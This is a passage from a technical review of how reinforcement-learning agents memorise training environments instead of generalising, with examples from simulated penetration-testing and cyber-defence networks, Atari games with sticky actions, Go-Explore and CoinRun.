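Ivanov, Sviridov and Burnaev (2019), in *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets*, found the same fault in collections of graphs, which are networks of points and connections that can represent molecules or social groups. They checked 54 data sets used to test classification programs. In more than 80% of them, at least a tenth of the graphs had a duplicate when compared by connections alone. Many of these duplicates differed once the labels on their points were compared too, but comparing labels would not distinguish two empty machines.

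Ivanov and colleagues split the test accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{test}} = \frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{test}}}\,\text{acc}_{\text{new}} + \frac{n_{\text{dup}}}{n_{\text{test}}}\,\text{acc}_{\text{dup}}$$

Here $n_{\text{dup}}$ is the number of test cases with a duplicate in the training set, and $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number without one. If an agent for scenario C has memorised its 18 training orders and fails on every other layout, it will still solve 78% of the held-out orders on average.

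Becker and colleagues required the agent to solve all of them, which is stricter. Even so, the memorising agent passes whenever every held-out order has a twin in training. With six held-out orders, the probability of this is

$$\frac{\binom{12}{6}\,2^6}{\binom{24}{6}} \approx 0.44,$$

because the six must come from six different layouts and there are two copies of each. With five held-out orders, it rises to 0.60. An agent that had only memorised its training orders would thus have about an even chance of passing by the time it had 18 or 19 of them. The real agent passed at 18, so the result for scenario C is hardly evidence of generalisation.

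The result for B is much better evidence. With 12 held-out orders, the chance that all of them had a twin in training is less than 0.2%. On average, about three of the 12 different layouts would have been missing from training, and the agent still solved them. But B is also the scenario where order matters least, because the agent can get the information it needs from any machine.

Scenario A has no duplicates, so its four held-out orders were new to the agent. The agent could still solve them without scanning, because the blind list of attempts works there too.

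### Networks that differ in more than their order

Every order in a scenario contains the same machines, so the third stage mainly tests whether an agent can treat the positions as interchangeable. The neural network's design can guarantee this without rotation.

Janisch and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network, which has separate weights for each position, with one that applies the same weights to every machine. The two did about equally well on the kinds of computer network they had trained on. The one with shared weights did better on computer networks of a different size and structure, although it had 4,684 adjustable parameters and the ordinary one had 77,294.

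*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports a starker difference between agents that defend a network. After the machine numbers were completely reshuffled, an agent that relied on their order scored about −1,951, close to the −1,999 of random play. The scores of two agents that ignored the order changed by less than 2%.

Suppose the machines also look alike until the agent scans them, as they might in the flat networks of Becker and colleagues. An agent that ignores position then cannot identify the machine that worked last time. Its expected return is the same in every order, so training it on one order is equivalent to training it on all 24.

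Such an agent could still memorise which machines a scenario contains. Becker and colleagues say that 72 environments are too few and that training needs many networks of different size and complexity. They do not expect their single-scenario agents to do well in the other scenarios without retraining. They also say that a ready-made list of what to try against each piece of software might make reinforcement learning unnecessary for scenario A.

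Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, tried the wider variation on the same simulator, generating a new network of five to eight machines for every episode and changing what the machines run. Each scan again reduces the reward by 1, and each attempt reduces it by 3. For comparison, they trained other agents on four fixed networks, one of each size.

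The agents trained on the four fixed networks averaged 195 on those networks but failed badly on 100 new ones. The agents trained on a new network every time averaged 167 on both training and test networks, so comparing only the training scores would have favoured the agents that did worse on new networks.

Constant variation still didn't guarantee that an agent would learn to scan. Simon and colleagues trained five versions of PPO that differed in how they handled past observations. The version with a Transformer-XL, a network that can look back over a long sequence, appears not to have learned to scan, and instead made every attempt in turn. The version that scanned most also earned the most reward. It received a running record of everything it had found, while the ordinary observation showed only the result of the latest action.

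The rewards gave the agents only a weak reason to scan. To gain the first level of access to a machine, an agent chooses among four kinds of attempt. Only one can work, and two scans reveal which. Ignoring the one in ten attempts that fail by chance, guessing takes 2.5 attempts on average and loses 7.5 points, while two scans and one attempt lose 5. Scanning therefore saves 2.5 points, in a task where the two most valuable machines are worth 100 each, and only if the agent remembers what both scans showed.

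Becker and colleagues suggest rewarding information gathering directly, but they did not try it. A bonus for every scan would encourage needless repeat scans, as in the box example. The simulator of Simon and colleagues uses a safer, one-time bonus for each newly discovered machine. However, this rewards the agent for finding machines, not for checking what they run before making an attempt.

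## A simulated network whose addresses are renamed

Becker and colleagues could list all 24 orders of their machines and train on most of them, but network addresses allow too many combinations for this. A subnetwork with 254 usable addresses offers about a trillion ways to assign them to five machines, so an agent in a real network will almost certainly meet addresses it never trained on. To measure how agents perform with unfamiliar addresses, researchers in a March 2026 study trained them on five versions of one simulated network that differed only in their addresses, then tested them on a sixth.

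### Five versions for training and one for testing

The study used NetSecGame, a simulator in which an agent explores a network and tries to reach a goal. According to Stratosphere IPS, the group that maintains it, the simulator can pick new addresses at random while keeping the relations between the subnetworks.

The network has two subnetworks of five machines each. The agent starts on a random machine in one of them and must discover the other, find the machine that holds certain data and deliver the data to a point outside. It can act only on machines it has discovered, so unlike the agent with the four boxes, it can't skip looking. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and the agent loses a further 10 points if it runs out of time.

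DDQN (double DQN) is a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating the value of actions. MAML and Reptile are meta-learning methods, which prepare an agent to learn new tasks quickly. The language model is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to run.

| Agent | Addresses in its input | Training episodes | Success on the sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | no | none | 6.0% |
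| DDQN on text embeddings | yes | not given | 0% |
| DQN, two variants | no | 5,000 | 2–3% |
| Reptile, after practice on the sixth version | no | 100,000 | 2.8% |
| MAML, after practice on the sixth version | no | 100,000 | 40.0% |
| Q-learning on roles | replaced by roles | 331,000 | 65.5% |
| Prompted gpt-oss-120b | yes | none | 95.1% |

These figures compare whole designs, which differ in much more than the learning algorithm. The language model and the DDQN agent's text encoder were extensively pretrained. The role-based agent relied on hand-written rules, and only MAML and Reptile could learn on the sixth version before the test. Because only one version was held out, we also can't tell how much the results depend on its particular addresses.

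The comparison is also a poor test of rotation, because only the meta-learning agents returned to all five versions throughout training. The DDQN and role-based agents trained on the versions one after another, and the DQN agents apparently did too.

### Why new addresses defeated the DDQN agent

The DDQN agent receives a text description of what it has discovered, including addresses. A pretrained encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a neural network uses the embedding to estimate the value of each action. The agent won every episode in all five training versions and none in the sixth version.

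To find out why, the researchers took states from one scenario, wrote them out with four different address ranges and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The points formed four separate clusters, one for each range. States that meant the same thing but carried different addresses lay far apart, so what the agent learned about one did not carry over to the other. (The plotting method, UMAP, preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the plot is good evidence that embeddings group by address but not of how far apart the groups are.)

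The address range therefore works like the layout number in the box example, and what the agent learned on five ranges is useless on a sixth.

The agent's outputs may have added to the problem. The neural network has one output for each action in a fixed list, and new addresses can change which action an output refers to. Reordering the machines had the same effect in Becker and colleagues' work.

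However, the paper contradicts itself about the training versions. Its results section reports 100% success on them, but its later analysis of behaviour reports 0% on a familiar version. The agent may have mastered each version in turn and lost the skill when it moved on to the next, as the parking agents did. If so, the fall from 100% to 0% is partly due to forgetting and would have happened without any new addresses.

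### The DQN agents that never saw an address

The DQN agents failed as well, although their input contained no addresses. For each pair of machines, one to act from and one to act on, they received 12 numbers, such as how many services the agent had found on the target and what share of the known machines it controlled. The two variants succeeded in 25% and 35% of test episodes when trained and tested on the same version, but in only 2–3%, below random play, when trained on five versions and tested on the sixth.

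The researchers interpret this as a failure to generalise to new addresses, but if the 12 numbers don't depend on the addresses, the agent faces the same task in all six versions and should do equally well on each. Addresses could still have an indirect effect. For example, if two machines have identical numbers, the agent may pick whichever comes first in a list sorted by address. But that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

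The agents' behaviour suggests another explanation. The researchers froze the trained agents and recorded how often they chose each kind of action in the episodes still running at each step. On a familiar version, the simpler DQN agent started by looking for services and data, gradually moved on to later stages, and settled into a fixed mix of actions after step 18. On the sixth version, it started more sensibly, by scanning the network, but then spent most of its time looking for services. Its success rate was about equally low on both, so the agent trained on five versions was already failing on those five, and the new addresses can't be the main reason it failed on the sixth. The agents that reached 25% and 35% had trained on only one version, so that comparison involves different training as well as a different test.

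This was hard to predict from the training scores. The two variants succeeded in 37% and 35% of episodes while training on the five versions, when they still chose some actions at random. Even with a single version, success fell from 48% to 25% for one variant and from 52% to 35% for the other once the random choices stopped. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can get stuck repeating a useless one, and an occasional random action may break the loop. The study doesn't test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why training on five versions of what should have been the same task produced worse agents than training on one.

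The agents of Becker and colleagues had skipped scanning, but the DQN, DDQN and Reptile agents that failed on the sixth version all kept scanning, often until time ran out. They rarely moved on to the later stages, so frequent scanning does not prove that an agent uses what it finds.

### Practising on the new network

MAML and Reptile both look for good starting parameters, from which a little practice on a new task goes a long way. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, write MAML's objective as

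$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[L_{\tau,B}\big(U_{\tau,A}(\phi)\big)\right].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the starting parameters and $\tau$ for a randomly chosen task. $U_{\tau,A}$ updates the parameters using some data $A$ from that task, and $L_{\tau,B}$ measures the error that remains on other data $B$. Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, is simpler. It trains on one task for several updates to reach new parameters $\tilde\phi$, and then moves the starting point part of the way towards them:

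$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \varepsilon(\tilde\phi - \phi).$$

With only one update per task, this amounts to ordinary training on all the tasks together.

Nichol and colleagues illustrate the difference with sine waves of random height and phase. The waves average to a flat line, so a network trained on all of them together learns to draw one. A network trained with MAML or Reptile also starts by drawing something close to a flat line, but after training on ten points from a new wave, it can draw the whole wave.

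In NetSecGame, both meta-learning agents used the same 12 numbers as the DQN agents. After practising on the sixth version for 150 episodes, the MAML agent had a 40% success rate over the next 350, while Reptile's stayed at 2.8%. Nichol and colleagues had themselves got negative results with Reptile in reinforcement learning, where ordinary joint training was hard to outperform.

It isn't clear what the MAML agent gained from its practice. Its input contained no addresses, so the sixth version should have looked familiar from the start, and the researchers did not measure its success before the practice. The agent had also trained on 20 times as many episodes as the DQN agents, and it chose its actions with some randomness, which may have kept it from getting stuck. But the Reptile agent had both advantages and still failed, so they can't fully explain the MAML agent's success.

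### Describing machines by their role

With rotation, the agent has to learn during training that addresses don't matter. The alternative is to represent the network so that it looks the same to the agent after its addresses are renamed.

Let $\sigma$ be a renaming of the machines. It changes the names in a state $s$ and in an action $a$ but nothing about how the network behaves, so the best achievable return is the same before and after:

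$$Q^*(\sigma s, \sigma a) = Q^*(s, a).$$

A representation $f$ has the symmetry built in if $f(\sigma s) = f(s)$ for every renaming $\sigma$ and every state $s$. If the designer also describes the actions without using names, training on one version of the network is enough, just as one order was enough for an agent that ignores position.

The role-based agent does this with hand-written rules that replace each address with a label, such as "a machine under the agent's control that offers these services". The agent learns a table of values for these labels, and a translator turns its chosen action into an action on a real machine. Over 100 repetitions of the test, the agent reached the goal in an average of 65.5% of episodes. Its mix of actions developed in much the same way on the familiar and new versions of the network.

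The drawback is that several machines may fit the same label, and the translator then usually picks one at random. If three machines fit and only one is right, the first attempt fails two times out of three. Another rule keeps the agent from proposing the same action on the same label twice. Taken literally, this would also stop it from trying the other two machines.

The labels might explain why the agent did worse on the sixth version. They include a running number, such as "host 0", and if the program numbers the machines in order of address, new addresses will change which machine gets which number. Random picking doesn't explain the drop, because the agent faced the same problem in training, where four of five runs reached 95% success.

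The paper also makes this agent look better than it was. It lists an average return of 62, close to the language model's 64. The figure appears to be a tenth of the agent's score under its own training rewards, which gave 1,000 for a success. Its successful episodes took 49.9 steps on average, so under the rewards that apply to the other agents, its return would be about

$$0.655 \times (100 - 49.9) - 0.345 \times 110 \approx -5.$$

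Addresses in the input do not always harm performance. The prompted language model read them as text, as the DDQN agent did, and reached the goal in 250 of 263 episodes. At each step, its prompt contained the rules, the current state and its last ten actions with their results. It had never trained on any of the versions, so it had not learned any old addresses. Twelve of its 13 failures came from using up its allowance of invalid actions. The study did not train the language model with reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether such training in one fixed network would make the model depend on the addresses.

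The researchers also tried a cheaper design in which the language model analysed the situation and smaller models, trained on the language model's earlier games, chose the action. This agent succeeded in 52.2% of episodes on a familiar version and 51.6% on the sixth. Its generalisation gap was close to zero, but it succeeded only about half as often as the language model alone.

How the simulator assigns new addresses also matters. Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame v0.2.0*, released after the study, preserves the "relative distances between hosts" when it changes the addresses. If "distances" means the numerical gaps between addresses, an agent could learn, for example, that the right machine is always three addresses after another one. Neither rotation nor a test on held-out addresses would expose that shortcut.

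### An agent that ignores which machine is which

In *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), Li, El Rami and colleagues trained an agent to reach one central server on a single network, and found that it still worked after they scrambled the addresses and names. They used CyGIL, a training environment that pairs a fast simulator with an emulated network running real software.

Li and colleagues first designed an observation with one row for each machine. It records facts such as the type of operating system and how many addresses the agent has collected, but not the addresses themselves, so changing the addresses makes no difference. However, the rows follow the order in which the agent discovers the machines, and an agent trained this way fails if that order changes. It also fails if the number of machines changes, even when the best sequence of actions stays the same. Li and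 colleagues decided against training on all the variations because it would take much longer and the number of possible variations is unlimited.

The second design instead removes the machines from the observation. For each kind of information that an action might need, it records only whether the agent has any and whether its latest action produced more. The agent chooses an action, and an existing tool carries out that action on every machine where it can. Training took about 70% longer than with the full observation but still less than an hour.

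Li and colleagues then tested the agent on four altered networks. They scrambled the addresses in one and the names and order of discovery in another. In the other two, they added and removed machines or moved important ones to different subnetworks. The agent reached its goal in all ten runs on each network.

The agent succeeded because none of these changes affected anything it could observe or had to choose. The machines kept their weaknesses, and the connections that mattered stayed open, so the same sequence of action types worked every time. An agent that had memorised this sequence and repeated each action until it worked would also have passed all four tests. The result is good evidence that the agent doesn't depend on names, but it doesn't show that the agent could solve a network that required a different sequence.

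The agent in this design never chooses a particular machine, so it also avoids the role-based agent's problem of choosing among similar ones. Li and colleagues accept this lack of choice for an attack in which being noticed doesn't matter. For tasks that require one precise target, they were working on a third design that lists the actions currently available.

### Using the connections between machines

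Agents that defend a network usually have to choose a particular machine. In the second CAGE Challenge, a contest for such agents, the standard observation gives each machine a fixed place in a list. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of swapping machines. Their best agent had come second in the contest with a score of −57, where 0 is perfect. After they swapped two servers, along with the software on them, it scored −172. Its score fell only to −71 when they added new routes for the attacker, even though this changed the network itself.

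Like the shared-weight network of Janisch and colleagues, a graph neural network avoids this dependence on position. It describes each machine by combining the machine's own properties with an average over its neighbours. The average doesn't depend on the neighbours' order, and machines with the same properties can still differ in their connections. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the scores of two order-independent agents barely changed when the machines were renumbered. On the original network, though, they scored −60.1 and −62.1, worse than the −57.3 of the agent that relied on order. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) combines a graph representation with a fixed number of actions, so that one agent can defend networks of different sizes without retraining.

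Sometimes the agent needs information contained in a machine's position in the list. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, point out that in the CAGE network the defender's commands always fail on the machine where the attacker starts. Only its position identifies that machine, and a graph leaves out that position. They therefore removed the machine from the agent's choices, along with a group of actions whose requirements were also visible only through position.

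They then trained graph-based agents on a network with 13 machines and tested them on seven networks with 10 to 16. The best agent scored a total of −113, compared with −78 for a set of seven ordinary agents, each trained for one of the networks, and −2,104 for untrained agents. Scores varied too much to be certain of the difference between the first two. Nyberg and Johnson note that giving each machine a unique label would let the agent tell them all apart again, but what it learned would then apply mainly to those machines.

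## Atari games played from a memorised sequence of buttons

Years before the network studies, researchers had found the simplest form of memorisation in video games. In 2013, Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) to encourage algorithms that could learn many different games. It lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, by reading the screen and pressing the buttons. But *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a review of how researchers were using the ALE, showed that a program could also score highly without using the screen at all.

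The console had no source of randomness. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, explain that many games instead use small differences in a person's response time to make each run different. But a program can press buttons at exactly the same moments every time. Resetting the emulator could have left different values in its timers and memory, but the ALE contained code that made every game start identically. The same sequence of buttons therefore always produced the same game.

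### The Brute

Some of Machado's co-authors had written an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this. It keeps a record of everything that has happened in an episode so far:

$$h_t = a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_t, o_t$$

Each $a$ is a button press, and each $o$ is the screen and any reward that followed. The Brute stores every history it has encountered in a tree that branches wherever it has tried different buttons. It needs to try each button only once at each point in the tree, because the result never changes.

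After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the last screen to the first and updates its estimate for every button it pressed:

$$\hat q(h,a) = r + \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for pressing $a$ after history $h$, and $h'$ is the longer history that results. Untried buttons have a value of minus infinity, so the estimate is the best score the Brute has achieved from that point.

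In the next episode, the Brute replays the best sequence it has found. At each step it has a small chance, well under 1% in the experiments, of pressing a random button instead. If this leads to a history outside the tree, the Brute has no record of how any button scores there, so it plays at random until the game ends. If the new sequence scores more than the old one, the Brute replays the new one from then on.

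The Brute uses the screen only to find its place in the tree and never generalises from what it shows. If a spaceship reaches the same position by two routes, the Brute stores two separate histories and applies nothing it learns about one to the other. In a deterministic game, it in effect searches for the best open-loop policy.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN on five games. Each algorithm trained for 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of play at normal speed. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes.

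| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but lost to it on the other three. Its worst result was on Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Random button presses probably rarely get the chicken across, so the Brute would have few useful sequences to replay. In an earlier evaluation under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

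### Sticky actions

To stop this, Machado and colleagues added a form of noise called sticky actions. At every frame, there is a probability $\varsigma$ that the emulator repeats the previous action $A_{t-1}$ and ignores the agent's new choice $a$:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. Holding a button down works as before, but about one in four button changes comes late. A sequence with ten changes runs exactly as planned about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10}$), and one with 100 changes about once in three trillion attempts. The average delay is only a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. According to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag.

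The table shows the scores when the algorithms both trained and played with sticky actions. The Brute's score fell to 308 on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders, while DQN's barely changed. A late button press can produce a screen that isn't in the Brute's tree, and from there it has nothing to replay. The Brute can estimate how often each screen follows a given button press, but it rarely encounters the same long history twice.

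Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions to replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. With sticky actions, an agent can release the controls before it reaches the edge and will probably be safe, but it can't protect itself from a random jump in the same way.

Learning algorithms can also come to depend on determinism. Machado and colleagues reprint a comparison, across 61 games, of two versions of an algorithm that evolves neural networks. The version evolved without noise did significantly worse when a little noise was added. The other, evolved with noise, scored lower in the deterministic games but was more robust.

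A lower score under sticky actions doesn't prove that an agent had memorised anything, though, because delayed button presses can also make a game harder. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes software for such experiments, reports that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, but Rainbow stayed ahead. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, retested Rainbow under the rules that Machado and colleagues recommend. Its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the human world record. But under those rules the agent also has more buttons to choose from, and losing a life no longer ends a training episode, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from sticky actions.

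### Why random starts are not enough

An older remedy was to make the agent do nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of each game. Many of the games run on timers, so a short wait changes where the enemies are and disrupts a single memorised sequence, but the game is still deterministic after the wait.

This leaves at most 31 versions of each game. The Brute can grow a separate part of its tree for each version and replay the best sequence for whichever one it recognises, which takes more searching but no new skill. In Freeway, waiting at the start has no effect. Other researchers started agents from positions recorded during human play, but Machado and colleagues point out that Brute-like methods still do well there, because the game is fixed from that position on.

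Giacobbe and Kroening used this limited variety to check trained agents for unsafe behaviour. They could run an agent through every game the random openings allowed, instead of estimating its behaviour from a sample. They wrote 43 safety rules, such as not letting the gun overheat in the game Assault, and found that all the agents they tested broke 24 of them.

### Noise does not move the walls

Sticky actions disrupt a timed sequence, but they don't change the layout. If the T-maze has sticky actions and its exit is always in the west, the list "north, north, west, west" works only three times in four, because the turn west may come late. An agent that goes north to the junction and then keeps pressing west will still get out without reading the arrow. A list with a few spare wests at the end would nearly always work too. An agent may benefit from tracking its own position when there is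 noise, but it still has no reason to find out where the exit is.

An experiment with small grid mazes shows that neural networks do memorise layouts despite the noise. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained A3C agents to collect objects that gave a reward and avoid others that carried a penalty. (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, who used random seeds, are a different group.) To measure memorisation, they flipped each object's reward to a penalty, or the reverse, with a probability of one half, and kept the flips fixed for each maze. An agent therefore couldn't use what it learned about the objects in one maze to predict their rewards in another, and it could score highly only by memorising the training mazes.

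Without added noise, agents trained on 1,000 of these mazes earned about 2.0 out of a possible 2.1 on them and slightly less than zero on held-out mazes. Zhang and colleagues then trained agents with sticky actions, random starting squares, or both. Random starting squares improved the held-out scores a little, but the agents still memorised the scrambled mazes almost perfectly.

Noise was also a poor test for memorisation. When Zhang and colleagues added noise only at test time, even agents that failed on held-out mazes kept high scores on their training mazes. Sticky actions barely distinguished agents trained on 10 mazes from agents trained on 10,000, although their scores on held-out mazes differed widely. A late move changes the agent's situation only slightly, and the network can usually recover because it responds to what it observes. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing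 on held-out layouts even when the environment is noisy.

DQN's steady scores in the table are good evidence that it wasn't replaying a timed sequence, but they don't show how it would do if someone rearranged the game.

### Go-Explore

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) deliberately memorises sequences of button presses, then trains a neural network to cope with noise. Its main test was Montezuma's Revenge, where the player may need hundreds of precise moves to get from one reward to the next, so an agent that explores by occasional random moves finds very few rewards to learn from.

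The first phase uses a deterministic game and no neural network. The program keeps an archive of situations it has reached, each with the button sequence that led there. To decide whether two screens show the same situation, it shrinks them to 11 by 8 grey pixels and checks whether they match. It then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a situation from the archive and restores the emulator to that point.
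2. It presses random buttons for up to 100 steps, usually repeating the last one.
3. It adds any new situations to the archive and replaces a stored sequence if it has found one that scores more, or an equally good one that is shorter.

The second phase adds sticky actions and random waits at the start. A neural network begins near the end of a memorised sequence and trains with PPO until it scores at least as much as the sequence did from there. The program then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats the training until the network can play from the beginning. The network earns reward for its score rather than for copying the sequence, so it can learn to recover from a late move or find a better route.

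Training from a single sequence worked in 40% of attempts, while training from ten worked in all five. The resulting networks averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts and about 11,500 for the best earlier algorithms.

In 51 of the 57 first-phase runs that completed the first level, the best sequence used a bug to keep the player in a treasure room where new gems kept appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues removed the sequences that used this bug before training the networks.

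*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports that its method beat the average human score on all eleven games that went through both phases, most of them known to be hard to explore. The final networks scored more than the average memorised sequence on seven games, the same on one and less on three. On Gravitar, for example, the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588. The gains came partly from giving each network ten sequences, so it could follow the best of them.

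Toromanoff and colleagues object to removing the noise during training because they consider it more realistic to train and test under the same conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most robots and similar systems will learn in simulators anyway, and that only the final behaviour has to be reliable. They agree that some agents must learn in the real world, where nobody can turn off the noise or restore an earlier state.

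For such cases, the 2020 paper includes a version of Go-Explore that can handle noise throughout because it trains a network from the start to return to earlier situations. With some hand-written information about rooms and positions, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, well above earlier algorithms but far below the 1.7 million that the two-phase version averaged with similar help.

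All these networks trained and played in the same rooms. Their scores show that they can handle delayed button presses, but not whether they could find their way through rearranged rooms.

### Training without the noise

Go-Explore adds the noise later, but Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, tested agents that never trained with it. They wrote their own simplified versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, small enough to list every state, and created 60 variants. To add noise, they changed the probability $p_{ij}$ that an action leads from state $i$ to state $j$:

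$$T_\delta = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_j \delta_{ij}}$$

$|S|$ is the number of states, and each $\delta_{ij}$ is a random number from a bell curve. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. With this noise, the game can occasionally jump to a state that the normal rules don't allow.

One group of agents trained in the noisy game and another in the normal game, and both then played the noisy one. In many variants, the agents trained without the added noise scored higher. Bono and colleagues compare this to learning tennis indoors before playing in the wind. They found similar results when they changed how the ghosts moved in PacMan or how the opponent's paddle moved in Pong.

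There were exceptions, mostly where the two groups had explored different parts of the game. In one PacMan maze, many state-action pairs came up for only one group, and the agents trained without noise did worse. The correlation between exploration and score was moderate in PacMan and weak in Pong, with absolute values of 0.43 and 0.26.

The advantage of training in the normal game must come from how well the algorithms learned in the 1,000 episodes they had. By definition, no agent can beat the best policy for the noisy game, and Q-learning should eventually find that policy by training in the noisy game if it explores enough.

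It also provides little evidence about memorised sequences, because the ghosts in the normal PacMan game already move at random, which would make a fixed list of moves unreliable even before the added noise. The maze was the same in training and testing. Most of the experiments used tables of values, and Bono and colleagues leave open whether the effect carries over to neural networks in general.

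### The current standard

By default, the ALE now uses sticky actions, which repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of 0.25, and its documentation strongly recommends keeping them. According to the Farama Foundation, game versions labelled v0 and v5 use this setting, but those labelled v4 have no sticky actions. An agent tested on v4 can therefore still benefit from a memorised sequence unless the researcher adds noise some other way.

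Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a fuller set of rules called SABER. It requires sticky actions in both training and testing, allows all 18 of the console's actions and gives the agent no signal when it loses a life. A game can run for up to 100 hours, but it ends after five minutes without reward. The reported score is the average over 100 consecutive training episodes, so there are no held-out layouts.

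The ALE can change more than the timing. Machado and colleagues added the console's original mode and difficulty switches, which can alter how a game works or give the player new actions. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Farebrother and colleagues (2018) used the modes to measure generalisation. They found that dropout and a penalty on large network weights, both standard ways of limiting overfitting in supervised learning, can also help game-playing agents.

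## Game levels by the thousand

An Atari game's modes give researchers only a handful of variants. A program that generates levels can supply millions, so researchers can vary the number of training levels and keep everything else the same. In the experiments below, agents needed between a few thousand and about 100,000 training levels before they performed as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

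### One level, four levels or a new one every time

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a simplified *Legend of Zelda*, where the player has to fetch a key and leave through a door without being killed by enemies. The game comes with five human-designed levels. The table shows average scores after 60 million training steps with A2C, a close relative of A3C.

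| Training levels | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Level 0 | 6.97 | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| Level 4 | −0.51 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.35 | 5.93 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 7.20 | 8.17 | 1.91 |
| A new generated level every episode | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | −0.62 |
| Maximum possible | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

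Agents trained on a single level got most of the points available there. On the other levels, they scored below random play in five of eight cases. Training on four levels helped somewhat, but those agents earned only 1.91 out of 8 on a fifth level.

The agents in the second-last row almost never met the same level twice. On new levels from the same generator, they averaged 3.56 out of a possible 6.87, while random play earned 0.22. They did worse on the levels designed by people, and on level 4 they too fell below random play. A generator can produce millions of levels and still leave out things that a person would include. In *Frogs*, another of the games, the generator never puts a river across the starting row, but one human-designed level has one there.

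### Counting levels in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced CoinRun, a game built to measure how generalisation depends on the number of training levels. A character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, which earns the only reward. Touching an obstacle on the way kills the character. (The coin never moves from the far right, which causes a separate problem that more levels of this kind can't fix.)

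The researchers trained eight agents, each on its own set of 100 to 16,000 levels. In every episode, a ninth agent got a random level from a supply of $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion, and it met roughly 2 million different ones. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. They used two neural networks, a small one designed for Atari games and a larger one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

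| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

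The small network overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and at 16,000 there was still a gap of almost 2 points between its scores on training levels and new ones. The IMPALA network's gap was that small at 4,000. Trained on 2,000 levels, IMPALA did about as well on new levels as the small network trained on an unlimited supply, so the number of levels an agent needs depends on its network as well as on the game.

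In *Rogue-Gym*, Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019) tested an agent that chose at random between running right and jumping right, and it completed about 62% of CoinRun's levels. Agents trained on only 100 levels solved two-thirds of new ones, so most of their success on new levels may have come from little more than heading right.

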